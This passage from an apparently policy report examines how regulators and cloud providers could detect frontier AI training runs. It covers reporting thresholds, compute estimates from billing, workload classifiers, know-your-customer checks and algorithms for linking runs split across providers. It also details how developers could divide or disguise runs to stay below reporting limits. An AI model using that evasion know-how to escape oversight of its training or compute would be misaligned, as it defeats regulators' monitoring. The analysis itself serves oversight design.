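| C | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 39 days |

Every rule that places a duty on the developer covers this run, even though the run changed providers twice. The rules differ in how much the developer has to disclose and in who else could find out.

| Rule | Who must report | Who sees enough to notice | Who could contradict a false report |
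|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, with a compute estimate, probably before training starts | Each provider sees a stage above 10^25 FLOP but has no duty to report it | The Commission, if it obtains the developer's documents or all three providers' records |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, without a compute figure | No provider sees 10^26 | An employee, or the attorney general in a lawsuit |
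| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, which also registers, without a compute figure | No provider sees 10^26 | The attorney general, or the state office if it demands more information |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | The developer | No provider sees 10^26, and each cluster is below the reporting size | The government, but only with records that providers had no duty to send |
| Proposed customer rule (never final) | Nobody, because the customer is American | Each provider sees its own stage | Nobody, because there is no declared total |

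Each cluster in the example has about 30% of the computing power that would have required its owner to report it under the executive order. A foreign developer would probably have gone unreported under the customer rule too. The order provisionally defined a reportable model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the reporting size, and a provider that hosted one stage on 30,000 H100s would have seen no evidence of either.

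Whether providers would report this run depends on the threshold. Each stage uses between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so all three providers would file a report if they had to report any customer that used more than 10^25 FLOP, but none would if the threshold were 10^26.

In California, an employee is the person most likely to expose a false statement. The law gives special protection to staff whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training jobs, and so knows the total compute used, may not qualify and would then have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

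### Developers' lawful use of several clouds

The example doesn't require bad intent, because leading developers openly buy compute from several competing companies. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute. Days later OpenAI and Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion agreement covering work from running ChatGPT to training new models. They expanded it in February 2026. Anthropic announced access to up to a million Google TPUs in October 2025, and in the same statement called Amazon its primary training partner. The next month it agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft.

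These statements show that no provider's own records fully account for the compute that customers like these use. A regulator also can't treat accounts with several providers as a sign of structuring, since that would put the best-known companies in the industry under suspicion. The statements don't show that either company has moved a single run from one provider to another, since much of the capacity serves finished models.

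### Checking developers' figures against providers' records

The main weakness of requiring developers to report is that they supply their own figures, with no independent technical check. California's lawmakers seem to have recognized this problem. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers and models the law covers.

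Defenders of developer duties reply that an authority can compare the declared figure with cloud providers' records. In the example, those records would show about 112 million H100-hours, enough for 4 × 10^26 operations at peak speed. If the developer declared only 9 × 10^25, just under the American threshold, its chips would have to have run at about 22% of their peak. That is less than half the rate the Commission assumes, so an inspector would ask the developer to explain the difference.

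The developer might answer that more than half of the chip-hours went to failed experiments, evaluations or a parent model. The EU's guidelines allow it to leave all of these out, and the American laws don't mention them. Providers' records can therefore reveal a large understatement, but the developer could still dispute a smaller one.

The comparison also needs all three sets of records. As Ansari notes, a provider's data cover only its own machines, not chips that the developer owns. The Commission's guidelines list the compute estimate and the method among the items in a notification, but not the names of the cloud providers. Requiring developers to name every provider and site, with the chip-hours used at each, would improve the notification with little extra work. A false list would be easier to catch than a false total, because any provider left off the list could contradict it.

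A list doesn't help if a developer declares nothing, so a scheme also needs reports from providers, at a lower threshold than the developer's. If a run uses at most k providers, at least one of them must host 1/k of it or more. To guarantee at least one report on a run of 10^26 FLOP divided among nine providers, their threshold would have to be at most about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Ansari describes a similar proposal by Egan and Heim, in which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the regulatory threshold.

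If Seferis and Fist are right that fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training, a developer could use at most nine. But a stage of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is only slightly larger than V4-Pro's main training stage, so a cluster far too small for a frontier run could handle it. A developer willing to divide its run that finely would therefore have more providers to choose from. The threshold would have to be even lower, and it would then apply to many more ordinary customers.

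## What one cloud provider can see of a training run

Requiring cloud providers to report large workloads only works if they can recognise them. A provider knows from billing how many chips a customer used and for how long, but it has only partial evidence of what the chips were doing and normally can't see the customer's code or data. Containers change this very little. A provider sees much less when the developer rents through a reseller, or when the customer controls all the software on the machines.

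### Four roles for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they already use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would have four roles. As securers, they would protect their data centres, and the models inside, from theft and attack. As record keepers, they would store information on how much compute each customer used. As verifiers, they would check who their customers are and whether their workloads match what they declared. As enforcers, they would limit or cut off customers who break the rules.

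Suppose a developer declares that it is training ten small models, each below a reporting threshold. The provider already has a record of how many chips the developer used and for how long. As a verifier, it could check whether the chips worked in ten separate groups or exchanged data as a single group. If they worked as a single group, the provider could alert the regulator and, as an enforcer, withhold further chips until the developer explained the discrepancy.

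Heim and colleagues consider record keeping highly feasible, because providers already do it to bill customers and detect fraud. Closing an account is just as feasible, but providers cannot currently block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. They judge that providers and careful customers can together stop most opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers. The provider's role in verification is the most uncertain, because it depends on how much the provider can observe.

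### What a container hides

Heim and colleagues sort the available data into five layers, from the customer's name down to its code. A provider can see more or fewer of these layers depending on how it rents out its machines. In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets a whole machine and runs all the software on it. In confidential computing, the hardware encrypts and isolates a workload so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The table applies the five layers to a container, a bare-metal rental and confidential computing.

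| Layer | Software in a container | Bare-metal rental | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login locations | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Chips rented and hours used | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Visible | Visible | Visible, apart from the content of the traffic |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Visible if the provider's monitoring software runs on the machine | Usually hidden unless the customer cooperates | Probably hidden in part |
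| Code, training data and settings | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden, but the customer may be able to prove selected facts |

Software in a container uses the same chips, power supply and network cables as any other software, so the provider can still measure its use of them. The container hides the training program from casual inspection, but providers' terms normally bar staff from examining customer data anyway, unless the customer permits it, the law compels it, or they need to do so to keep the cluster working.

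The layers also differ in how easily a customer can falsify them. According to Heim and colleagues, customers can fake much of their identity information, but altering the billing data is very difficult or impossible. Customers could disguise their power use, network traffic and chip activity by changing how the workload runs, though this would probably slow it down.

Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews between October 2023 and February 2024 that they often collect readings from clusters and individual machines already, to improve their services. Some of these readings come from performance counters on the chips. The H100's counters track operations, memory accesses and power use, as Ansari explains, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults and not to resist tampering. (Counters built specifically for oversight are a separate proposal.)

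Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. If a developer moved a trillion-parameter model to another provider, the old provider would have a record of roughly 16 TB leaving but would not know whether the data was a checkpoint, a dataset or a backup.

### Estimating compute from a bill

Heim and colleagues call estimating a customer's compute use "compute accounting". The simplest method is the hardware formula that the European Commission gives developers: number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation. The provider's bill lists the number of chips and the time, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed, but the bill doesn't show utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips reached.

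Suppose a customer rents chips equivalent to 50,000 H100s for 60 days, or 1,440 hours of 3,600 seconds each. Counting in H100-equivalents means that the same sum works for newer chips. At the full 10^15 operations per second for each H100, the cluster would do

50,000 × 1,440 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Assumed utilisation | Estimated compute |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30% | 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
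| 40% | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP |

The highest estimate is two and a half times the lowest. If all the chips worked on one model, the model would pass the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws at a utilisation of about 39%, so the provider couldn't tell from the bill alone whether those laws cover it. The provider could be almost certain that the model was above the EU's threshold of 10^25, which it would pass at a utilisation of 4%.

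Peak speed is uncertain too, because it depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. A provider that doesn't know which format the customer used could be wrong by up to another factor of two.

Even specialists can make mistakes when converting operations to chips. Heim and colleagues write that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. The formula gives about 1.6 × 10^26 for those figures, so 38,000 chips would be enough. A regulator that sets a threshold in chips instead of operations should check the conversion carefully.

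The bill is much more useful for ruling customers out. A customer with 500 H100s for 90 days could do at most 3.9 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits, or twice that at 8 bits, so it can't have passed 10^25 with that provider, however efficient its software. A provider can rule out most of its customers this way without examining anything they ran.

For the few customers who remain, the provider can measure utilisation instead of assuming it. Performance counters measure it most directly. Memory traffic and power use are rougher guides, and power does not rise in proportion to the work done. Even a perfect measurement gives only the total for all of the customer's work, which is an upper limit on the size of any one training run at that provider.

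Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the rate at which a customer uses compute. If the customer in the example ran at 40% utilisation and left after 20 days, it would have used only about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The rate would still show that its cluster was large enough to pass 10^26 FLOP within two months, which is a reason to ask where the work went next.

### Telling training from other work

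Workload classification means inferring from outside signals, such as power and network use, whether a workload is AI training. Heim and colleagues divide AI work into design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning) and deployment. They expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. They also expected the machines to exchange data in regular patterns and have little contact with the internet.

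The most frequently cited result comes from the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains readings from more than 3,000 workloads that ran on AI chips. A classifier trained on these readings reached 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues describe its task as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, or designs. Ansari describes the result as identifying AI training, which is a different task, because a classifier might reliably distinguish an image model from a language model and still fail to detect whether either is being trained or serving users.

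The test conditions were also easier than those in a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the labelled workloads themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and they tested only a few hardware set-ups. Other studies reached similar accuracy on general high-performance computing workloads, some using only power readings.

Heim and colleagues point out that 95% accuracy may still be too low, given the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large workloads, ten of which are undeclared training runs, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time for both the undeclared runs and the other workloads. It would catch nine or ten of the undeclared runs but also flag about 50 of the other 990 workloads, so more than four in five of its alarms would be false.

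Ansari, writing in April 2026, reports that no published study has measured the real false-positive rate for detecting training runs from power use. His example is BLOOM, a large language model whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of 150 kilowatts. A steady load like that is easy to notice, but climate simulations and financial modelling can produce one too. Ansari adds that researchers have not systematically tested classifiers against customers who disguise their workloads, and that accuracy falls when a run is spread across providers.

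Newer training methods probably make it harder to classify a workload as training, even when nobody is hiding anything. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program scores them, and the training software updates the model. While the model is generating answers, the chips do much the same work as when it serves the public. If the model practises using online tools, it may also access the internet often. The signs of training that Heim and colleagues expect fit the main pre-training stage much better than they fit reinforcement learning. This matters because California and New York count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds.

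Heim and colleagues recommend combining classifiers with other evidence. A provider would list the few hardware set-ups it offers that can train a frontier model and collect sample readings from each. Customers who rent one would declare how they intend to use it. The classifier would compare the declaration with the readings, and staff would follow up the doubtful cases. This seems a better use for an unreliable classifier than sending its alarms straight to a regulator, because an honest customer can easily explain a mismatch.

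### Know-your-customer checks

A provider's compute estimate is of little use if the provider doesn't know who the customer is. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a solution borrowed from banking. US providers would identify any customer whose compute passes a threshold, keep records, look for fraud, and report customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. The government could also require providers to refuse service.

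Egan and Heim would set the threshold in total operations, because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. The government would revise the threshold regularly as training became more efficient. Egan and Heim see cloud access as easier to control than chip exports, because a provider can stop renting out a chip at any time, while a government can't recall one that has left the country.

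The scheme also includes the warnings Ansari describes at fractions of the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and H100s running at 50% utilisation, warnings at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the threshold would come at about 14, 28 and 42 million chip-hours. A regulator could require a different step at each, such as confirming who owns the customer at the first, asking for a declaration at the second and notifying the government at the third.

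Warnings like these would have caught part of the three-provider run described earlier, even though no provider hosted 10^26 FLOP. Provider A's share, 8 × 10^25 FLOP, would have crossed the thresholds for all three warnings. The shares at Providers B and C would both have crossed the second threshold, C's only just. A customer could avoid the warnings by opening many small accounts under different names, so the provider has to add up the compute used by all accounts that belong to the same owner.

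Finding a customer's real owner can be hard. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the people who ultimately control a company. This would be far too expensive to do for every cloud customer. It is realistic for frontier training because so few customers rent the large clusters it requires, but much less so for training runs near 10^25 FLOP, which need only a couple of thousand chips.

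### Screening in late 2026

Egan and Heim wrote in 2023 that US cloud providers had no duty to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI compute. The Commerce Department's proposal never established that duty, even for foreign customers, and the industry is still debating whether there should be a general one.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2023), asked Congress in Senate testimony to make AI developers know their customers, the cloud they use and their content. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers amid rising security fears* (2026) reported on 8 December that he would renew his call that day for rules requiring cloud providers to screen customers who develop AI on their machines and report questionable behaviour. Smith also argued that the checks would add some protection around open-weight models, which anyone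 can download and modify.

Microsoft's president wants screening alongside much broader regulation, and also asked Congress to empower an agency to set safety standards for AI, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026). Microsoft's support is significant because the company would have to carry out the checks. But its support isn't good evidence that the checks would be cheap, since a company of its size can afford compliance staff more easily than its smaller competitors can.

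Nvidia has reportedly begun screening the customers of neoclouds, smaller companies that buy its GPUs and rent them out, without waiting for a law to require it. Before it allocates any chips, each neocloud must hand over a list of its customers and the capacity each one needs. This account comes from The Information, as retold in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement.

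Other reports point the same way:

- In July, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia builds a white list*, reported that Nvidia had cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half and tightened its vetting in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan.
- In early November, Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, described an instruction to data centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms.
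- By 26 November, after a new US rule on remote access to chips, sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to CNBC's reporting as relayed by Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*.
- Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

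These measures are mainly about export controls and allocating scarce chips. A customer list shows who plans to rent capacity, but not whether they then trained a model or how much compute it took. Nvidia also has no evident duty to pass the lists to a regulator. The lists could still be valuable, because Nvidia may see the same customer's name on those of several small clouds that don't share records.

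### Where the provider sees less

Resellers hide developers' identities from the cloud provider. If a reseller rents 5,000 chips and divides them among 20 clients, the provider can count the chips but has only the reseller's name. GPU marketplaces rent out machines belonging to many owners, so each owner may see only a small part of a job. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal addressed part of this problem by requiring foreign resellers of US cloud services to identify their customers too. A monitoring scheme that excludes resellers would be easy to avoid, at least for runs of a few thousand chips. Secretly assembling 100,000 chips through a marketplace seems less plausible.

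In bare-metal rentals, the provider loses most of the readings from inside the machine. It can still measure power at the rack and traffic at the network switches, and it still has billing records. But it can classify workloads less reliably, and it has to assume a utilisation rate instead of measuring it. The same is broadly true of confidential computing. Neither hides a large cluster, so a threshold based on chip-hours would still work with both.

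Developers that own their data centres, such as Google and Meta, leave a more serious gap because they have no outside provider. This gap affects some of the largest runs in the world. Heim and colleagues propose applying the same duties to a company's internal supply of compute, and Egan and Heim's scheme allows this. Doing so would create records where there might otherwise be none, but the company would be checking itself, which is hardly better than the self-reporting that provider records are supposed to correct. Independent evidence about these companies' runs has to come from elsewhere, for example from chip sales or power supplies.

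### The privacy objection

Customers have good reason to dislike this kind of monitoring. How much compute a developer uses, and when, can reveal its plans for the next model. Some of the biggest cloud providers also compete with their customers in AI. Critics of the Commerce Department's proposal, which covered every foreign customer of US cloud services, complained that it would invade privacy, do little against cyberattacks and make American providers less competitive.

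Heim and colleagues reply that their own scheme is much narrower. It would cover only the few customers with frontier-scale workloads and rely mostly on data that providers already hold. A regulator could get summary figures on request, but detailed records would stay with the provider unless an investigation or a court case required them. Egan and Heim go further and argue that monitoring usage requires no privacy trade-off, because the provider already has the information. That claim is too strong, because a customer that accepts its provider's billing records hasn't agreed to let a government see them.

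The objection is stronger for the deeper layers of data. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that detailed readings from machines could expose something about a customer's data, and they want providers to state in their terms of service what they collect and how they use it. Confidential computing might eventually help. For example, a developer could use it to prove that it did not train on a particular dataset without showing the provider its code or the rest of its data. But in 2024 confidential computing was still unproven for these purposes in commercial use.

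For now, a monitoring scheme can avoid most of the intrusion by starting with billing records and collecting more data only when a customer approaches a threshold. This would sacrifice little, because billing records are also the hardest data for a customer to falsify.

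## Linking the stages of a run that moves between providers

In sequential structuring, a developer trains a model at one provider, stops before reaching the reporting threshold, and resumes from the checkpoint at another, so no provider's records cover the whole run. Seferis and Fist consider this the most practical way to divide a run because it changes the logistics but hardly changes the training.

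Heim and colleagues point out that linking the stages is fairly straightforward if they all run at one company, even in different data centres, because the company holds all the records. It is much harder when the stages run at competing companies that don't share their records. Seferis and Fist propose two algorithms for that case, one to identify possible training workloads and one to add them up.

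### Five assumptions

Their argument depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
2. Providers can record each workload's hardware, duration, network traffic and chip activity without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers can establish who their customers are.
4. Providers report large workloads, and the customers behind them, to one another or to a central body.
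5. A developer wants its model within about 18 months.

The assumption about identity is doubtful. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted in June that US cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers or to share that information with the government, although Seferis and Fist write that the law already requires verification.

A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 partly addresses the problem of linking accounts across providers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres with such chips now have a strong reason to identify a customer's ultimate parent, which anyone trying to link accounts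 also needs to know.

The 18-month assumption is more about competition than danger. A model that could help someone build a weapon is still dangerous even if it arrives three years late, when better models exist. Seferis and Fist add that the delay would give governments time to react, which is a better reason to want the delay.

### Sorting the workloads

Algorithm 1 checks three properties of a workload against fixed limits: its total compute, its speed in FLOP per second, and the bandwidth between its machines.

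- If the customer declares the workload as training, or it reaches all three limits, the label is "training".
- If it reaches one or two of the limits, the label is "potentially training".
- If it reaches none, the label is "non-training".

For a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a compute limit of 10^24, because many smaller workloads could add up to one reportable run. They would set the speed limit so low that a frontier model would take three to four years to train below it. With three years, or 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, the limit is

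R = 10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

or about 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. The bandwidth limit would match the fast links in modern AI clusters.

These limits are easy to reach. A customer with 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation passes 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. In a simulation by Rahman, 32 H100s were enough to train a model with that much compute within two years. Almost any job on a modern training cluster would probably reach the bandwidth limit. Algorithm 1 therefore excludes ordinary cloud customers but few of those who rent an AI cluster.

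*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that this defence needs every provider to classify workloads reliably, and that it fails if customers can disguise training as something else. This is only partly right. Algorithm 1 classifies workloads by compute, speed and bandwidth, not by their pattern of activity, so training that resembles a chatbot service still gets the label "potentially training". Seferis and Fist argue that a disguise can add activity but can't reduce the compute, speed or bandwidth that training needs. That is too strong, since low-communication training needs less bandwidth and training on fewer chips is slower, but a workload has to stay below all three limits to escape the label. The objection is more serious at the next step, when an inspector has to decide which of the many flagged customers are training a model.

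### Adding up the stages

Algorithm 2 takes one customer's flagged workloads and goes through every time interval between the start of the earliest and the end of the latest. Within each interval it adds up workloads that follow one another. It calls for an inspection if

S ≥ 10^26 FLOP or S/t ≥ R,

where S is their combined compute and t is their combined duration. (It treats simultaneous workloads separately, according to how much data they exchange.)

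Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in five equal stages, each at a different provider. Each stage uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which takes 25,000 H100s about 46 days at 40% utilisation. With a week for each move, the whole run takes about 260 days.

| Provider | Days | Report with a threshold of 10^26 | Report with a floor of 10^24 | Running total at a central body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
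| A | 1–46 | None | 4 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 |
| B | 54–100 | None | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| C | 107–153 | None | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| D | 160–206 | None | 4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| E | 214–260 | None | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |

The total passes 10^26 halfway through the stage at Provider C, around day 130. If C reports only when the customer leaves, the alarm comes on day 153. If C reports when the customer books the machines, the alarm can come before day 107, while the model is still below the threshold. Algorithm 2 allows for early reporting because its input includes workloads that customers have submitted but not started.

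However, the algorithm's input does not include finished workloads. As written, it would drop A's stage from the list before C's stage began, and the total would not reach 10^26 unless the customer booked several stages ahead. This looks like a mistake in the specification, since the algorithm is meant to add up stages over time, but anyone who implements it has to correct the mistake. A central body should keep records of finished workloads for at least the 18 months that Seferis and Fist allow for a run, and preferably for three years.

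The speed test would flag the run much sooner. The developer in the example trains at 10^19 FLOP per second, about nine times the limit, so Algorithm 2 would trigger an inspection during the stage at Provider A, before there was a second stage to link. But it would also trigger one whenever any other customer kept more than about 2,600 H100s busy with work that might be training.

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, recommended warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, and wanted providers to share information about customers who come close to it. Each stage in the example reaches only 40%, which is below the reporting floor, so none of the five providers would have issued a warning. Heim and Egan also suggested that providers tell the government every six months how much compute they had contracted to each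 region. That might reveal a surge in demand from one country, but it wouldn't identify the customer.

With the lower floor, the total can stay above the threshold even if some reports are missing. If any two of the five providers failed to report, the central body would still count 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A run closer to the threshold has less margin. If the developer trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in five equal stages, one missing report would reduce the total to 9.6 × 10^25, too low to meet the compute test.

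### Whose workloads belong together

Algorithm 2 begins with a single customer identity. If five companies each rent one stage, it produces five totals of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, all below the compute threshold. The speed test would still flag each company, but an inspector would then have to discover that all five had worked on the same model. Seferis and Fist leave this to KYC checks.

Egan and Heim list what those checks should collect, including the company's registration, address, directors and tax number. The list also covers the names, aliases, nationality and official identity number of the people behind the company. They use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25% of it. Five partners with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to work out who had substantial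 control.

Egan and Heim's scheme and their later submission to the Commerce Department both depended on a US law that required companies to disclose their beneficial owners from January 2024. The Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States in March 2025, so American providers can't rely on the law to identify the owners of domestic customers.

Experience with export controls suggests that tracing ownership is difficult even for companies legally required to do it. Parker Poe (2026), a US law firm, examined a rule that extends export restrictions to the affiliates of blacklisted companies. It found that no commercial screening tool could add up ownership stakes across the US lists, and that European privacy law and Chinese anti-sanctions law might prohibit companies from obtaining ownership data. Cloud providers could investigate their few frontier-scale customers by hand, but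 more money and staff wouldn't help if the law of a customer's country blocked access to the records.

Ownership checks also miss companies that cooperate without owning one another. One firm could train a model for six weeks and pass the checkpoint to an unrelated partner under a contract. In that case, the transfer of the model is better evidence than the company register. A central body could search providers' traffic records for a transfer of many terabytes out of one provider, followed soon afterwards by one of similar size into another. A developer could make the link harder to spot by storing the file elsewhere between the two transfers, but a match would be a good reason to ask both companies what they had trained.

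### Does a divided run still need more than ten providers?

Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold makes structuring impractical because a new generation of models generally needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is slightly above the compute used to train today's largest models, a developer of the next generation would have to divide the run among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each of them. Finding that many providers with enough free capacity would be hard, especially without attracting attention.

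The arithmetic works only if the threshold is close to the compute used to train existing models. Heim and colleagues give 10^26 FLOP as an example threshold, but Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which Rahman cites, is 2.1 × 10^25. A model trained with ten times as much compute as GPT-4 would have needed just three providers to stay below the threshold at each. The table shows the fewest providers that various runs would need to avoid being reported, if every provider had to report any customer that reached the threshold.

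| Training run | Compute in FLOP | Providers needed, threshold of 10^25 | Providers needed, threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5 (estimate) | 6.6 × 10^25 | 7 | 1 |
| The five-stage example | 2 × 10^26 | 21 | 3 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 51 | 6 |

By these estimates, GPT-5 took about three times as much compute as GPT-4, and Grok 4 took about 24 times as much, so compute does not reliably grow tenfold between generations. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could have split even the largest known run among six providers and kept each part below the threshold. The argument therefore does not hold today, though it would for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

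It looks much stronger with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but each stage is then much easier to host. A developer dividing a run of 10^27 FLOP into 11 stages below 10^26 would need about 57,000 H100s at each provider for 46 days. Dividing a run of 10^26 FLOP into 11 stages below 10^25 would require only about 5,700 at each provider for the same time, which is less than 0.04% of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted in late 2025.

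The assumption that there are fewer than ten capable providers also depends on the size of a stage. Heim and colleagues named nine leading "hyperscalers", or very large cloud companies, in 2024: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, Meta, Apple, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. That list is a poor guide to where a developer could rent chips in 2026, because it includes Meta, which mostly uses its own compute, and leaves out CoreWeave, which now supplies leading laboratories. Fewer than ten may still be about right as a count of the providers that can rent out 100,000 H100-equivalents at once, but it is probably much too low for those that can host a stage.

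Seferis and Fist say that the exact number of providers is not important. For their algorithms, that is true as long as every provider reports, because a central body can add up 30 reports as easily as five. But with more providers, it is more likely that one of them is outside the scheme.

Better training methods weaken the argument further. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP in late 2023 would need less than 4 × 10^24 FLOP three years later, and its developer would have no reason to divide the run. They argue that experts should therefore revise the thresholds regularly.

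### False alarms

Seferis and Fist support their algorithms with reasoning and haven't run them on real or simulated customer records. They acknowledge that public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training. They accept false alarms to avoid missing a dangerous run, and assume the extra inspections will be affordable because so few companies can pay for frontier training.

That would be reasonable if only frontier developers reached the limits. Many companies that have never trained a frontier model would reach them too, though nobody has measured how many. The 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count would be enough for about 5,800 clusters of 2,600 chips. Far fewer customers than that would be flagged, because the biggest companies each hold many times 2,600 chips.

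Some of these customers would be running finished models for the public (inference), and newer studies suggest that inspectors could clear many of them using power readings. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be doing only inference. Its method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the most effective disguise, it caught at least 87% over a day of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, that disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267%.

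*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports less reassuring results for disguised training. Its classifier recognised 94 to 100% of ordinary training across 17 models, but only 30 to 74% of training under the hardest reported disguise. Hardening the classifier raised that to only 48 to 88%. The classifier had more difficulty with new disguises than with new models. But the four disguises in the study slowed training by 28 to 69%, making a secret run longer and more expensive, which is a considerable deterrent for a developer already short of chips.

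Power readings don't help an innocent company that is training models. If a developer trains five unrelated models with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP each, Algorithm 2 adds them up to 1.25 × 10^26 and flags the developer for inspection, although no single model comes near the threshold. The largest laboratories would always be under suspicion for the same reason. That matters little for companies that already report their models, but a mid-sized developer would have to show an inspector which checkpoints belonged to which model.

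Providers could measure the problem cheaply by applying both algorithms to last year's billing records, counting the customers flagged, and asking a sample of them what they had been doing. The results would show roughly how many inspectors a regulator would need, which a government should know before it makes such a scheme compulsory.

### What a shared reporting body would need

A body that collects providers' reports has to recognise when reports from different providers concern the same customer. If one provider files a tax number and another a trading name, automated matching will fail. Seferis and Fist suggest using customer identifiers instead of legal names to protect privacy, but every provider then has to derive the same identifier from the same official record. The identifier should also point to the ultimate owner, or each new subsidiary would look like an unrelated customer.

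Providers need a different method for customers below the reporting floor. Heim and Egan recommend private set intersection, as did their earlier paper (Egan and Heim). This cryptographic method lets two organisations find the names that appear on both their lists without revealing the rest of either list. Providers would learn that a customer close to the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere, but would learn nothing about each other's remaining customers.

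*Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) applies this to banks. A financial intelligence unit, the government office that receives banks' reports, has a list of suspects. It can't simply send the list out, because a bank might tip off a customer and would also see the names of people who aren't its customers at all. The unit can instead turn the list into a polynomial that equals zero only for the ID numbers on it. For a list that contains only 3 and 7, the polynomial is

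P(x) = (x − 3)(x − 7).

P equals zero for customer 7 and −4 for customer 5. The calculation is encrypted, so the bank never sees the list, and random masking hides the nonzero values, so only whether each result is zero is visible. Financial intelligence units in the EU have used a related privacy-preserving method, Ma3tch, for more than a decade, so this kind of matching can work across institutions and borders.

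A match shows only that a customer appears on both lists, not how much compute it used, so the reporting body would still have to ask both providers for their usage figures and add them up. Matching also fails if the customer has a different ID at each provider. Matching can detect sequential structuring only if providers keep former customers on their lists, because a developer has usually left one provider by the time it starts at the next.

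Competition law is a reason to share information through a central body rather than directly between providers. Egan and Heim warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another. They take some hope from a joint statement by the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That precedent is not very close, because a warning about a computer virus reveals little about a company's business, while a list of its biggest customers and what they buy would be valuable to a competitor. Heim and Egan suggest one-way reporting from industry to government, which avoids most of the problem. Egan and Heim add that legislation could protect providers from liability.

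### How well the same approach works for money laundering

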